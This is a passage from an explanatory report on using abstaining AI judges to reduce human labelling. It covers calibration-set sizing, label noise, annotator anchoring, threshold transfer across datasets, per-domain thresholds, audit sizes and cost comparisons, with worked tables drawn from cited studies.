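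*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that cascades reduce cost more than they reduce errors. On seven datasets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge in its group for 6% to 47% of the cost. The largest accuracy gain over the best single judge in a group was under 4 points, on a dataset where that judge was weak. A judge from another group was more accurate than the cascade on the same pairs.

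## How many labels humans still have to give

Coverage describes only what happens after the threshold is set. People must first label the calibration items, and because the number of these items doesn't depend on the size of the batch, labelling them can cancel most of the saving on a small one.

### The count

Suppose a batch has N items, calibration takes n human labels, and the judge then covers a share C of what it sees. If the calibration items come from the batch itself, people label those n items and whatever the judge abstains on among the rest:

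human labels = n + (1 − C)(N − n)

labels saved = C(N − n)

If the calibration items come from somewhere else, such as a set of older answers, their labels do not reduce the work on the batch:

human labels = n + (1 − C)N

labels saved = CN − n

With a separate calibration set, the saving is negative until the batch reaches N = n/C items. The table uses figures from Jung and colleagues, whose cascade covered 63.2% of Chatbot Arena at an 85% target with 500 calibration labels.

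| Batch size | Calibration items | Human labels | Labels saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | from the batch | 684 | 316 | 32% |
| 1,000 | separate | 868 | 132 | 13% |
| 10,000 | from the batch | 3,996 | 6,004 | 60% |
| 10,000 | separate | 4,180 | 5,820 | 58% |

With 10,000 items, the saving is close to coverage and the source of the calibration items hardly matters. With 1,000 items, the saving is only half of coverage even with the better source. The two sources always differ by (1 − C)n labels, here 184, because that many of the calibration items would have needed a human label anyway.

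A separate set breaks even at 791 items in this example. The break-even point rises quickly with the target because coverage shrinks. Llama-70B covered 7.2% of MT-Bench at a 95% target with 1,000 calibration labels, so a separate set would reduce total labelling only after about 13,900 items. If the separate labels already exist, the saving is CN.

The count n should cover every label the method uses, including any that train a confidence score. The learned score in the previous section needed about 3,000 labels before calibration began.

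### The best calibration size

More calibration labels usually raise coverage, but each one also goes to an item that the judge might have labelled itself. Badshah and colleagues measured how SCOPE's coverage grows with the size of the calibration set. The table applies their results for Llama-70B on MT-Bench at a 90% target to batches of three sizes, with the calibration items taken from the batch.

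| Calibration labels | Coverage | Saved, N = 2,000 | Saved, N = 10,000 | Saved, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.0% | 702 | 3,582 | 35,982 |
| 100 | 44.2% | 840 | 4,376 | 44,156 |
| 200 | 49.9% | **898** | 4,890 | 49,800 |
| 500 | 54.1% | 812 | **5,140** | 53,830 |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 548 | 4,932 | **54,252** |

For 2,000 items, 200 labels give the largest saving, although coverage keeps rising up to 1,000 labels. Between 200 and 500 labels, each extra label raises coverage by 0.014 percentage points, which saves less than a quarter of a human label across the roughly 1,650 items still unlabelled. But the judge would have handled the extra labelled item about half the time, so labelling it loses about twice as much saving as it adds.

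Larger batches justify larger calibration sets. In this series, increasing the calibration set from 200 labels to 500 reduces the total number of human labels once the batch exceeds about 4,100 items, and increasing it from 500 to 1,000 does so at about 40,000. The last figure is rough because it depends on a coverage difference of only 0.7 points.

Badshah and colleagues conclude that 200 labels are enough for most of the benefit, but these results make small calibration sets look slightly better than they are. Qwen-14B's average coverage of MT-Bench was 54.1% with 100 labels and 50.6% with 1,000, probably because small samples produce some thresholds that are too lenient by chance, which raises the average. SCOPE's guarantee limits only average risk, so individual calibrations can miss the target, and part of the apparent saving comes from those that do.

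A team that needs its own threshold to be reliable would use the exact binomial test, which allows a lower rate of disagreement when the sample is small. At a 90% target, if the judge accepts half of 200 calibration items, the test allows 5 disagreements in those 100. If the judge accepts half of 1,000, the test allows about 8 per 100. Llama-70B's coverage falls steeply between about 92% and 95% agreement, so 200 labels would probably leave it with little coverage, and the best calibration size would be well above 200. A stricter target also requires a minimum number of labels, whatever the batch size.

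About 100 labels can be enough when the fallback is another AI judge. Li and colleagues used that many local labels to decide when the cheap judge JEV should pass an item to GPT-6. Choosing the threshold with a statistical margin, instead of the sample average, cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Limiting the loss of accuracy in this way is a looser requirement than a fixed rate of agreement on accepted verdicts.

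### Cheap calibration labels are a false economy

Calibration labels are a small part of the total, but errors in them affect every later item. In the label-flipping experiment described earlier, Llama-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell to 14.7% with 5% of the labels wrong and to 2.2% with 10% wrong. At those coverage levels, the saving on a batch of 10,000 items, 1,000 of them used for calibration, would fall from 4,932 labels to 1,323 and then to 198.

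Noise reduces coverage more for some judges than for others. At 5% noise, Qwen-14B's coverage of MT-Bench fell only from 50.6% to 46.7%, because many of its confident verdicts were reliable enough to meet the stricter target that noise imposes. At 10% noise, its coverage fell to 13.7%. At 15%, none of the four judges covered more than 2% of any of the three main datasets.

Collecting extra labels to correct annotators' mistakes is therefore worthwhile. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the others. A second person labels all 1,000 calibration items, and a third decides the 95 or so on which the first two disagree. This takes about 1,095 extra labels and reduces the label error rate to 0.7%. Interpolating between the measured points gives coverage of about 49%, which saves about 4,400 labels. Subtracting the extra labels leaves a saving of about 3,300, compared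 with 1,323 when each item has a single label.

Rechecking only the labels that contradict the judge would take even less work, but it would make the judge look more reliable than it is, because wrong labels that match a wrong verdict would go uncorrected. With 5% label errors, a threshold that appears to give 90% agreement would really give about 89.5%. A team could accept that difference or set its target slightly higher.

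Random errors reduced only coverage in this experiment, and average risk stayed within the target. Errors that lean towards the judge are more dangerous because they make it look more reliable than it is, so the true risk can exceed the target. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this kind of influence with 410 annotators, who gave more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Seeing a language model's suggestion did not make them faster, but it moved their labels strongly towards the suggestion. When models were scored against these labels, F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

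Suppose calibration annotators see the judge's verdict and adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (an invented figure). A true risk of 14.3% then looks like 10%, so coverage rises and the guarantee fails, and the calibration data can't reveal the problem. Annotators should therefore label calibration items without seeing the verdict. They should label abstained items the same way, because the judge was unsure about those items and showing its verdict produced no gain in speed in the experiment.

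### From labels to hours

As noted earlier, the items left to people may take longer than average. Let t be the time a person needs for an abstained item, relative to an average one. If the calibration items come from the batch, the share of working time saved is

(1 − t(1 − C)) × (N − n)/N

With 10,000 items, 500 calibration labels and 63.2% coverage, this is 60% when t = 1 and 43% when t = 1.5.

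The value of t for chatbot answers is unknown. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although recording them would take little effort. The nearest evidence comes from a simpler task. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 25 people chose 31,854 times which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

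If every abstained item were like the ties and every accepted item like the clearest cases, t would be 1.3 and the saving 50%. For comparisons of chatbot answers, t could be higher or lower. Reading the answers takes about as long whether or not the choice is close, which brings t closer to 1. But Jung and colleagues instructed their annotators to look up facts they were unsure of, and a search can take much longer than reading.

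If a project has the same number of people label every item, the share of labels saved does not change. Many projects instead ask two people and bring in a third only if those two disagree, so items the judge abstains on may need more people. If Jung and colleagues had used three people for every pair, their agreement figures would mean that two randomly chosen people disagree on about 37% of abstained pairs and 20% of accepted ones. An abstained pair would then need 2.37 people on average and an accepted pair 2.20, a difference of only 8%. Extra time per person seems likely to reduce the saving more than extra people would.

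### What the labels cost

Jung and colleagues paid $15 an hour for judgments on everyday chat, but experts cost far more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents. The researchers valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large law firms at $1,000 an hour. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

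The next table applies these rates to the batch of 10,000 with 500 calibration labels, where the judge saves 6,004 verdicts. It assumes one person per item and 1.92 minutes per verdict.

| Annotators | Hourly rate | One verdict | All 10,000 by hand | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online annotators | $15 | $0.48 | $4,800 | $2,900 |
| Lawyers, data company | $125 | $4.00 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| Oncologists, highest rate | $500 | $16.00 | $160,000 | $96,000 |
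| Lawyers, large firms | $1,000 | $32.00 | $320,000 | $192,000 |

At 1.2 cents per verdict, GPT-6 would judge the whole batch for $120, a small cost in every row. Setting up and maintaining the system also takes staff time. At the lowest rate, the saving is $2,900, and a few days of an engineer's work could cost more than that.

Savings per item are largest in expert fields, where coverage is also hardest to predict. The expert rows use the 63.2% coverage measured on ordinary chat, so they are less certain than they look. In the legal study, GPT-5.4's ordering of the three quality levels had an average rank correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' ordering, so an AI judge might cover much less legal work at a demanding target.

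The median also understates the average time, since a few documents take very long. Yang and colleagues recorded about 242 hours for some 3,000 evaluations, including both choices and detailed scores, or 4.8 minutes each. They valued that time at $48,500.

Simplifying the labelling task can save about as much human effort as using the judge. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document against a list of criteria. Choosing between two documents instead cut the median time by 59%, about the same as the share of labels the judge saves on the large batch. However, a choice does not show which criteria a document failed.

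Medical evaluation can take even longer. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 sets of scoring criteria. Each set took an average of 17.7 minutes, which comes to about $29.50 at $100 an hour. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test set, physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of writing and reviewing 80 cases. Writing tests and criteria takes more work than giving a verdict, but these figures give an idea of what expert time costs.

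The AI may not be cheaper than human labellers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) put the cost of crowdworkers at £0.41 per example, including platform fees and labels from three people. It estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each time. A model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025 per example.

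### Spot checks

A careful team also has people check some accepted verdicts. If it checks a share s of them, the saving falls to (1 − s)C(N − n). In the batch of 10,000, checking 10% reduces the saving from 6,004 labels to 5,404, and checking 25% reduces it to 4,503.

Checking a fixed percentage of verdicts is a poor rule, however, because the precision of a check depends mainly on the number checked. Spot checks, like calibration, therefore require a smaller share of a large batch. Measuring an agreement rate near 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 randomly chosen verdicts, or 6% of the accepted items in the large batch. In the batch of 1,000, the judge accepts only 316 items, and the same precision would require checking about 174 of them, or 55%.

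Choosing carefully which items people label can make each label more informative. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) proposed seven ways to choose them and improved the precision of one common reliability measure by up to 41% over random choice. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends more human ratings for the types of item where AI ratings predict human ones poorly. Both papers aim to estimate overall figures, such as a judge's reliability. The tests that set a confidence threshold, however, assume a random sample, so calibrating on hand-picked items requires a correction for the selection.

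### Savings in practice

The fullest account of labour saved comes from TikTok, where human annotators check videos against the platform's rules. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a model's label when the probability of a violation is very high or very low. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and a second person decides if the first disagrees with the model. The system divides work between model and people as an abstaining judge does, although it classifies single videos instead of comparing answers.

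Human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. The target was overall quality no worse than human labelling alone, which is looser than a guaranteed rate of agreement on accepted labels. For sexually suggestive content, human labelling reached an F1 of only 0.73.

A search over thresholds had suggested that the model could take over 38.2% of the work for the same category, but it took over only 27%. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. Second reviews could explain the whole gap if people disagreed with the model on about 18% of the uncertain videos. The 38.2% estimate may also have been too high, because the search picked the best of many thresholds on one set of data with no safety margin.

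The paper overstates the money saved. It puts the cost of a commercial model's label at 0.34 to 0.51 times that of a human label and reports savings of 13–18% for sexually suggestive content. These savings follow only if the model's cost is counted just for the videos it labels, but it also has to process the videos on which it abstains. Counting the cost for every video turns the saving into a loss of 7–24%, unless a cheaper model screens the videos first. On the company's own hardware, where a model's label costs 0.068 times as much as a human one, the saving is still about 20%.

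Quality checks do not change the comparison at TikTok, because staff check accepted model labels at the same rate as human ones. Training labels might change it, since one of the models learned from one to five million human-labelled videos, depending on the category. If those labels had to be collected for training, a model that saved 27% would need to process 3.7 million videos to offset each million of them. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day across all categories, so a platform of that size can offset its training labels within weeks or months, but few evaluation teams have that volume.

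Texas divides the work similarly when scoring written answers in its state school exam, using an automated program trained to score them. According to the Texas Tribune (2024), people scored 3,000 responses twice to set up the program, which refers answers to people when its confidence is low. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of responses to human scorers and also uses their scores to monitor the program.

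Two news outlets reported different staff numbers, but both show a cut of about two thirds in human scorers, somewhat less than the three quarters of responses that the program scores alone. The Tribune reported about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and fewer than 2,000 planned for 2024. The Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with a net saving of about $9.8 million. These figures count people hired, and neither outlet reported hours.

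When schools dispute scores, people have to score those answers again, which adds back some of the work. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that about a third of the scores Dallas schools challenged went up. Schools choose which tests to challenge, so that share is weak evidence of the program's overall error rate.

Savings can also be much smaller. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of software engineering data in which language models could replace 9% to 33% of manual labelling without significantly changing agreement between annotators, as long as the model's confidence determined which items people still labelled.

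## What happens when new items differ from the calibration set

The guarantees above assume that new items come from the same population as the calibration items, but often they do not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, while the items a judge later evaluates reflect ordinary use.

The confidence threshold is fixed, so coverage on new items depends only on how confident the judge is about them, while risk depends on how often the judgments it accepts are wrong. If the judge is as confident on the new items as on the calibration set but less accurate, it will accept the same share of items and get more of them wrong.

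### The same threshold on another dataset

Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on one dataset and used it on another, at a 90% target. Each cell gives coverage, then the error rate among accepted verdicts, averaged over 500 random splits.

| Calibrated on | Used on | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 59.0% / 9.8% | 89.1% / 9.9% | 98.2% / 9.8% | 93.3% / 9.8% |
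| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 59.6% / 15.7% | 87.6% / 18.3% | 98.0% / 19.3% | 91.7% / 18.9% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 63.1% / 14.9% | 88.4% / 18.7% | 97.7% / 20.3% | 92.5% / 17.1% |
| MT-Bench | MT-Bench | 24.8% / 9.8% | 50.6% / 9.8% | 50.6% / 10.0% | 54.8% / 9.9% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 35.0% / 4.9% | 58.5% / 3.9% | 67.4% / 3.5% | 61.8% / 5.3% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 29.2% / 7.9% | 44.6% / 9.1% | 50.5% / 9.0% | 58.2% / 9.9% |
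| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot Arena | 43.4% / 10.0% | 46.6% / 9.8% | 55.2% / 9.9% | 58.4% / 10.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 39.5% / 12.2% | 52.1% / 10.3% | 56.2% / 10.7% | 55.0% / 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 44.2% / 6.7% | 59.8% / 4.3% | 71.3% / 3.8% | 61.8% / 5.3% |

With its RewardBench threshold, Llama-70B accepted 92% to 93% of items on all three datasets, but its error rate nearly doubled on MT-Bench, from 9.8% to 18.9%. On Chatbot Arena, Qwen-32B's accepted verdicts were wrong 20.3% of the time, about the same as its 20.8% error rate without abstention.

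The judge's confidence barely drops on the harder items. On average, Llama-70B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 6 points on RewardBench and 14.5 points on MT-Bench. If all of that difference is overconfidence, its average confidence falls by 3 points, from about 94% on RewardBench to 91% on MT-Bench, while its accuracy falls by 11.

For a batch of 10,000 pairs like those in MT-Bench, people label only 830 pairs with the RewardBench threshold, instead of 4,520 with proper calibration. This saves 3,690 labels but raises the number of wrong verdicts from about 540 to 1,730, roughly one extra error for every three labels saved.

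A threshold set on different items can also be too strict, which wastes human work. With its MT-Bench threshold, Llama-70B accepted only 61.8% of RewardBench, with 5.3% error, when proper calibration would have let it accept 93.3%. People would have to label another 3,150 items in every 10,000, and the error rate would be lower than the user asked for.

Thresholds transferred between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally difficult, for only one of the four judges, Llama-70B. The other three exceeded the 10% limit when they used a Chatbot Arena threshold on MT-Bench, and Qwen-7B reached 12.2%. Badshah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that thresholds transfer between the two datasets.

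### Why unlabelled items give no warning

A team can monitor coverage without human labels, but coverage barely changed in the worst transfers above. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee accurate confidence in a new domain using only unlabelled items from that domain. They consider two domains that look identical to the judge, one where 25% of answers are correct and another where 75% are. Whatever confidence the method assigns, it is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

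They also tried several remedies on 13 judges that scored answers in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. Giving more weight to the labelled items that most resemble the new ones made no difference, because questions in different domains had so little in common that no labelled items were similar. Comparing a judge's accuracy in the two domains was also little help. The difference in accuracy correlated only weakly with how badly a correction transferred (0.25 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's), and measuring it requires labels from the new domain anyway.

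A few of those labels are better used to adjust the confidence scores directly. An adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new domain made the scores less accurate in 9% of cases with one formula and 12% with another, compared with 13% and 34% for an adjustment fitted to the old domain. However, 16 labels are too few to certify a 90% target under the exact binomial test.

### New models and new search results

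Milder changes did much less harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on one random group of chatbots and tested on another, as described earlier, their cascade still met its target in 90.7% to 100% of runs.

This test changed only the models that wrote the answers. The questions and votes came from the same website, and dividing the models at random makes the new ones about as strong as the old ones on average. In practice, a new model is often stronger than its predecessors. As described earlier, GPT-4 agreed with people less often when two models were closely matched, and the search-assisted judge covered much less of PopQA when a stronger model wrote the answers. The test therefore supports reusing a threshold for models of similar quality, but it is weak evidence for reusing one for a much stronger model. The inconsistency in this series' agreement figures, noted earlier, is another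 reason for caution.

Search results also change over time. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and kept the old thresholds. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. Average error stayed below the target in all ten settings. Coverage of TriviaQA rose from 63% to 68% at a 90% target, while coverage of HotpotQA fell from 74% to 72% at an 80% target.

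The search results had partly changed. Ignoring page order, the average overlap between the old and new top three was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where sharing two pages out of three scores 0.5. The questions, answers and judge stayed the same, and the correct answers to trivia questions rarely change in three months, so news questions would be a harder test. Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change of task, judge or answering model.

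*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a similar result for long factual answers. Thresholds set on one collection gave higher error on another, but the error stayed broadly in line with the targets.

### A failing domain behind a good average

A judge can meet an overall target and still be unreliable in one domain, even if the mix of items never changes. Suppose a batch has 8,000 pairs of everyday chat answers and 2,000 pairs of legal answers. The judge is wrong on one in eight chat pairs and one in three legal pairs, so its overall error is 16.7%. At a 90% target, the straight-line model predicts 60% coverage. If the judge is equally confident in both domains, a single threshold accepts 60% of the pairs in each.

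| Domain | Accepted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4,800 | 360 | 7.5% |
| Law | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| Both | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |

The batch as a whole meets its target, but one in five accepted legal verdicts is wrong. If legal pairs later make up half the batch, coverage stays at 60% but the overall error rate rises to about 14%.

This problem predates AI judges. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves.

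A separate threshold for each domain solves the problem but requires more labels. Suppose each threshold must be set using 200 accepted calibration items. With a single threshold and δ = 0.1, the exact test allows 14 errors. For two thresholds to both hold with the same overall probability, the team gives each one δ = 0.05, and the test allows 12. The next table uses the straight-line model to find the coverage at which the judge makes the allowed number of errors. The calibration items come from the batch.

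| Threshold for | Pairs | Errors allowed | Coverage | Calibration labels | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both domains together | 10,000 | 14 | 42% | 476 | 4,000 |
| Chat, with another for law | 8,000 | 12 | 48% | 417 | 3,640 |
| Law, with another for chat | 2,000 | 12 | 18% | 1,111 | 160 |
| Chat only, people label law | 8,000 | 14 | 56% | 357 | 4,280 |

Calibrating the two domains separately takes 1,528 labels, more than three times as many as a single threshold, and saves 3,800 labels instead of 4,000. The legal threshold is hardly worthwhile, because it takes 1,111 calibration labels to save 160. The team does best by having people label all the legal pairs. This saves 4,280 labels, more than the single threshold does, because legal errors no longer force a strict threshold on the chat pairs.

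The number of labels needed per domain rises with the number of domains. At a 90% target, the minimum number of error-free accepted items per domain is 22 for one domain, 29 for two and 44 for ten, so ten domains need at least 440 accepted items in total.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested models on science questions grouped by difficulty. When the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, a single threshold missed a 90% target in up to 47% of trials, compared with about 10% without a shift. Protecting every group by certifying each one separately lowered coverage by 22 points for one model and 37 for another. That loss is probably larger than necessary, since only about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong when the target allowed 10%.

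*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the judge's confidence so that it is accurate within many groups at once. A single confidence threshold would then imply similar reliability in each group. The method improved judging on five datasets, but it can only correct for groups that the team can identify.

### How many accepted verdicts to audit

To detect a failure like Llama-70B's on MT-Bench, a team has to check some of the accepted verdicts. It has people label a random sample without seeing the judge's choices, and raises an alarm if the number of disagreements reaches a threshold set in advance. The table shows how well audits of different sizes distinguish the 10% error rate that the target allows from the 19% error rate in that transfer, using probabilities from the binomial distribution.

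| Verdicts audited | Alarm at | False alarm if error is 10% | Alarm if error is 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 disagreements | 6% | 63% |
| 100 | 15 | 7% | 88% |
| 135 | 20 | 5% | 91% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 97% |

If the team audits 135 of the 9,170 verdicts Llama-70B would accept in a batch of 10,000, or 1.5%, it will catch the failure about nine times in ten. With an audit of 50 verdicts, it would miss the failure more than a third of the time.

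Smaller failures are much harder to detect. Distinguishing the 12.2% error rate that Qwen-7B reached on MT-Bench from a 10% rate would take about 1,700 audited verdicts, with the same 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. SCOPE used 1,000 labels for its main calibrations, so recalibrating on the new items would take fewer labels than the audit.

An audit of the whole batch can also miss a failing domain. In the chat and law example, a random sample of 135 accepted verdicts would include only about 27 legal ones. To check the legal verdicts as reliably as the whole batch, the team would need to sample about 135 of them.

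After an alarm, the team can use the audit labels to calibrate any stricter threshold, because the audited verdicts above that threshold are a random sample of what it would accept. If the current threshold is instead too strict, the team can compare the judge's withheld verdicts with the labels people have already given the abstained items. Together with the audit, this comparison shows how far the team can lower the threshold.

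## Comparison with full human labelling and with unfiltered AI judging

A team with 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers can use the AI judge's verdict on every pair, have people label every pair, or let the judge abstain on some pairs and have people label those. The table compares these options, along with a fourth in which people label the same number of pairs as in the third, but chosen at random. It uses figures that Badshah and colleagues report for SCOPE with Llama-70B on Chatbot Arena at a 90% reliability target. The judge's verdict differs from the human label on 19.0% of all pairs. When it may abstain, it gives a verdict on 58.3% of pairs, and 9.9% of those verdicts are wrong. The figures leave out the labels used for calibration.

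| Way of working | Human labels | Errors left | Agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered AI judging | 0 | 1,900 | 81.0% |
| Random review | 4,170 | 1,108 | 88.9% |
| Abstention with human review | 4,170 | 577 | 94.2% |
| Full human labelling | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

The figure of 1,900 errors is for a judge that sees each pair in both orders, as SCOPE requires. When Llama-70B judges each pair only once, it makes about 1,980 errors. Full human labelling has no errors only because the human label defines the correct verdict here.

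### What the confidence score adds

Llama-70B would have been wrong on 1,323 (32%) of the 4,170 pairs where it abstains. People who review those pairs correct all 1,323 errors. If they reviewed the same number of random pairs, they would correct only about 792, because the error rate among random pairs is 19%. They would have to label about 6,960 random pairs to correct 1,323 errors.

The confidence score is still far from perfect. The judge's verdict would have matched the human label on 2,847 of the abstained pairs, and 30% of the judge's errors are among the pairs it accepts.

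### Agreement over the whole batch

When accepted pairs meet a 90% target, human review of the rest raises agreement over the whole batch to about 94%. A user who needs only 90% overall can therefore set a looser target for accepted pairs. Under the straight-line model, a judge with overall error e makes ec² errors per incoming pair at coverage c. Setting 0.19c² equal to 0.10 gives 73% coverage and a target of about 86% for accepted pairs. People then label about 2,750 pairs instead of 4,170. Random review would need about 4,740 labels to reach the same overall agreement.

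The measured figures for MT-Bench give a similar result. If we interpolate between Llama-70B's coverage at the 85% and 90% targets, a target of about 86% for accepted pairs gives 90% agreement overall, and people label 28% of the batch instead of 46%.

A target for the whole batch also avoids the gap in SCOPE's proof. The loss is now 1 if the judge accepts a pair and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can only lower this loss, so standard conformal risk control applies. The team picks the most lenient threshold at which

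(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10

where k is the number of accepted errors among all n calibration items. With 1,000 items, this allows 99 errors. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. For a guarantee on each calibration with δ = 0.1, the exact binomial test allows 87.

Under the same model, the least certain pair accepted with the looser target has a 28% chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable in a batch of training data, where only the total amount of error matters. If somebody will act on individual verdicts, the target for accepted items is the right one.

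### How far to trust the human labels

Each Chatbot Arena pair has only one vote. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people agree 81% of the time when ties are excluded. At that rate, a second person relabelling 10,000 pairs would disagree with the original votes on about 1,900, which matches the number of errors unfiltered Llama-70B makes here.

In Jung and colleagues' panel, 9.8% of votes on accepted pairs and 18.5% of votes on pairs where the judge abstained went against the majority. At those rates, full human labelling with one vote per pair would give about 570 votes against the majority on accepted pairs and about 770 on the rest.

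The judge's 577 remaining errors about equal the number of minority votes expected on the accepted pairs. Some of Llama-70B's errors are surely real, but the panel figures come from a different system, so this comparison cannot show how many. Still, paying one more person to label each accepted pair could replace a majority verdict with a minority one almost as often as it corrects a mistake.

A judge that predicts the majority's choice can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If a share p of people prefer the majority's answer, the judge matches a random person with probability p, while two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, the judge matches a person 80% of the time, and two people match 68% of the time.

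It is doubtful that real judges do this well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three software-engineering datasets in which several people had rated each item. The datasets covered code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. For every criterion, people disagreed at least partly on more than a third of the items. The ratings of nearly half the change descriptions differed by two points or more on a five-point scale.

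Earlier studies of these datasets compared the AI judge with the median human rating but compared people with one another, which favours the judge because the median is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, the best judge from each original study agreed with the panel less than a person did on all three datasets. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

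Some judges seemed to beat people on the items people disputed most. To test this, He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the rest of the panel. Selecting items on which raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement, so anyone outside the panel looks good by comparison. Low human agreement on abstained items is therefore a poor reason to let the judge decide them. Collecting several votes per item would give a more reliable label but cost several times as much.

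### When unfiltered judging or full human labelling is better

The best of the three options depends on how many human labels it is worth using to correct one error. With abstention, people correct 1,323 errors using 4,170 labels, or about 3.2 labels per error. Labelling the accepted pairs as well takes another 5,830 labels and corrects another 577 errors, or about 10 labels per error. Unfiltered judging is therefore best if correcting an error is worth less than about 3.2 labels, abstention if it is worth between about 3.2 and 10, and full human labelling if it is worth more than about 10.

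Unfiltered judging is also enough when the judge already meets the overall target, as Qwen-32B does on RewardBench for a user who needs 85%.

Unfiltered AI judging may also be enough for checking answers against a reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three experts and 54 AI judges score 1,994 answers this way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.801. Of the AI judges, 27 passed a test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and four of those agreed with people slightly more than a person usually would.

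The test is fairly lenient. A judge passes if its average kappa is no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. The less consistent the experts are, the easier the test is to pass. These judges also had a correct answer to compare with, which nobody has for most chatbot questions.

Full human labelling is still cheaper when the batch is small, because calibrating the judge also requires human labels, or when the judge would accept almost nothing, as with Qwen-7B on JudgeBench. An expert team with a few hundred legal documents and a 95% target should probably label them all.

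### When only the average matters

Often nobody needs a verdict on each pair. A developer may only want model A's win rate, meaning how often people prefer it to model B. Letting the judge abstain, skipping the human review and reporting the win rate on the accepted pairs takes the least human work, but it can give the wrong win rate even if every accepted verdict is correct.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that abstention biases results whenever it is related to how well the evaluated model performs. Such a relation is likely, because judges abstain more often when two answers are close in quality. In an invented example, a judge accepts 58.3% of pairs, and people prefer model A's answer on 70% of those and on 50% of the rest. Model A's true win rate is then 61.7%, but the accepted pairs alone give 70%.

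Human review of the abstained pairs removes this bias. The 577 errors among the accepted pairs can still shift the win rate by up to 5.8 points if they all favour the same model. With unfiltered judging, the shift can be up to 19 points. The actual shift is usually smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Even a judge that has high agreement with people can rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of items, its scores are certain to rank two models correctly only when the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For Llama-70B judging without abstention, this threshold is 38 points.

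An AI judge can even rank models in reverse order. This happens if it scores their answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. Any other question a model gets right is then one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks the correct answer as a mistake, and the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

### Correcting the judge's average

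A small random sample of human labels can remove the bias without anyone reviewing the uncertain pairs. The judge evaluates everything, people label n random pairs, and the team uses those pairs to measure how far the judge's average is from the human one. For a win rate, each verdict counts as 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. The estimate is

win rate = (judge's average on the N unlabelled pairs) + (human average − judge's average on the n labelled pairs)

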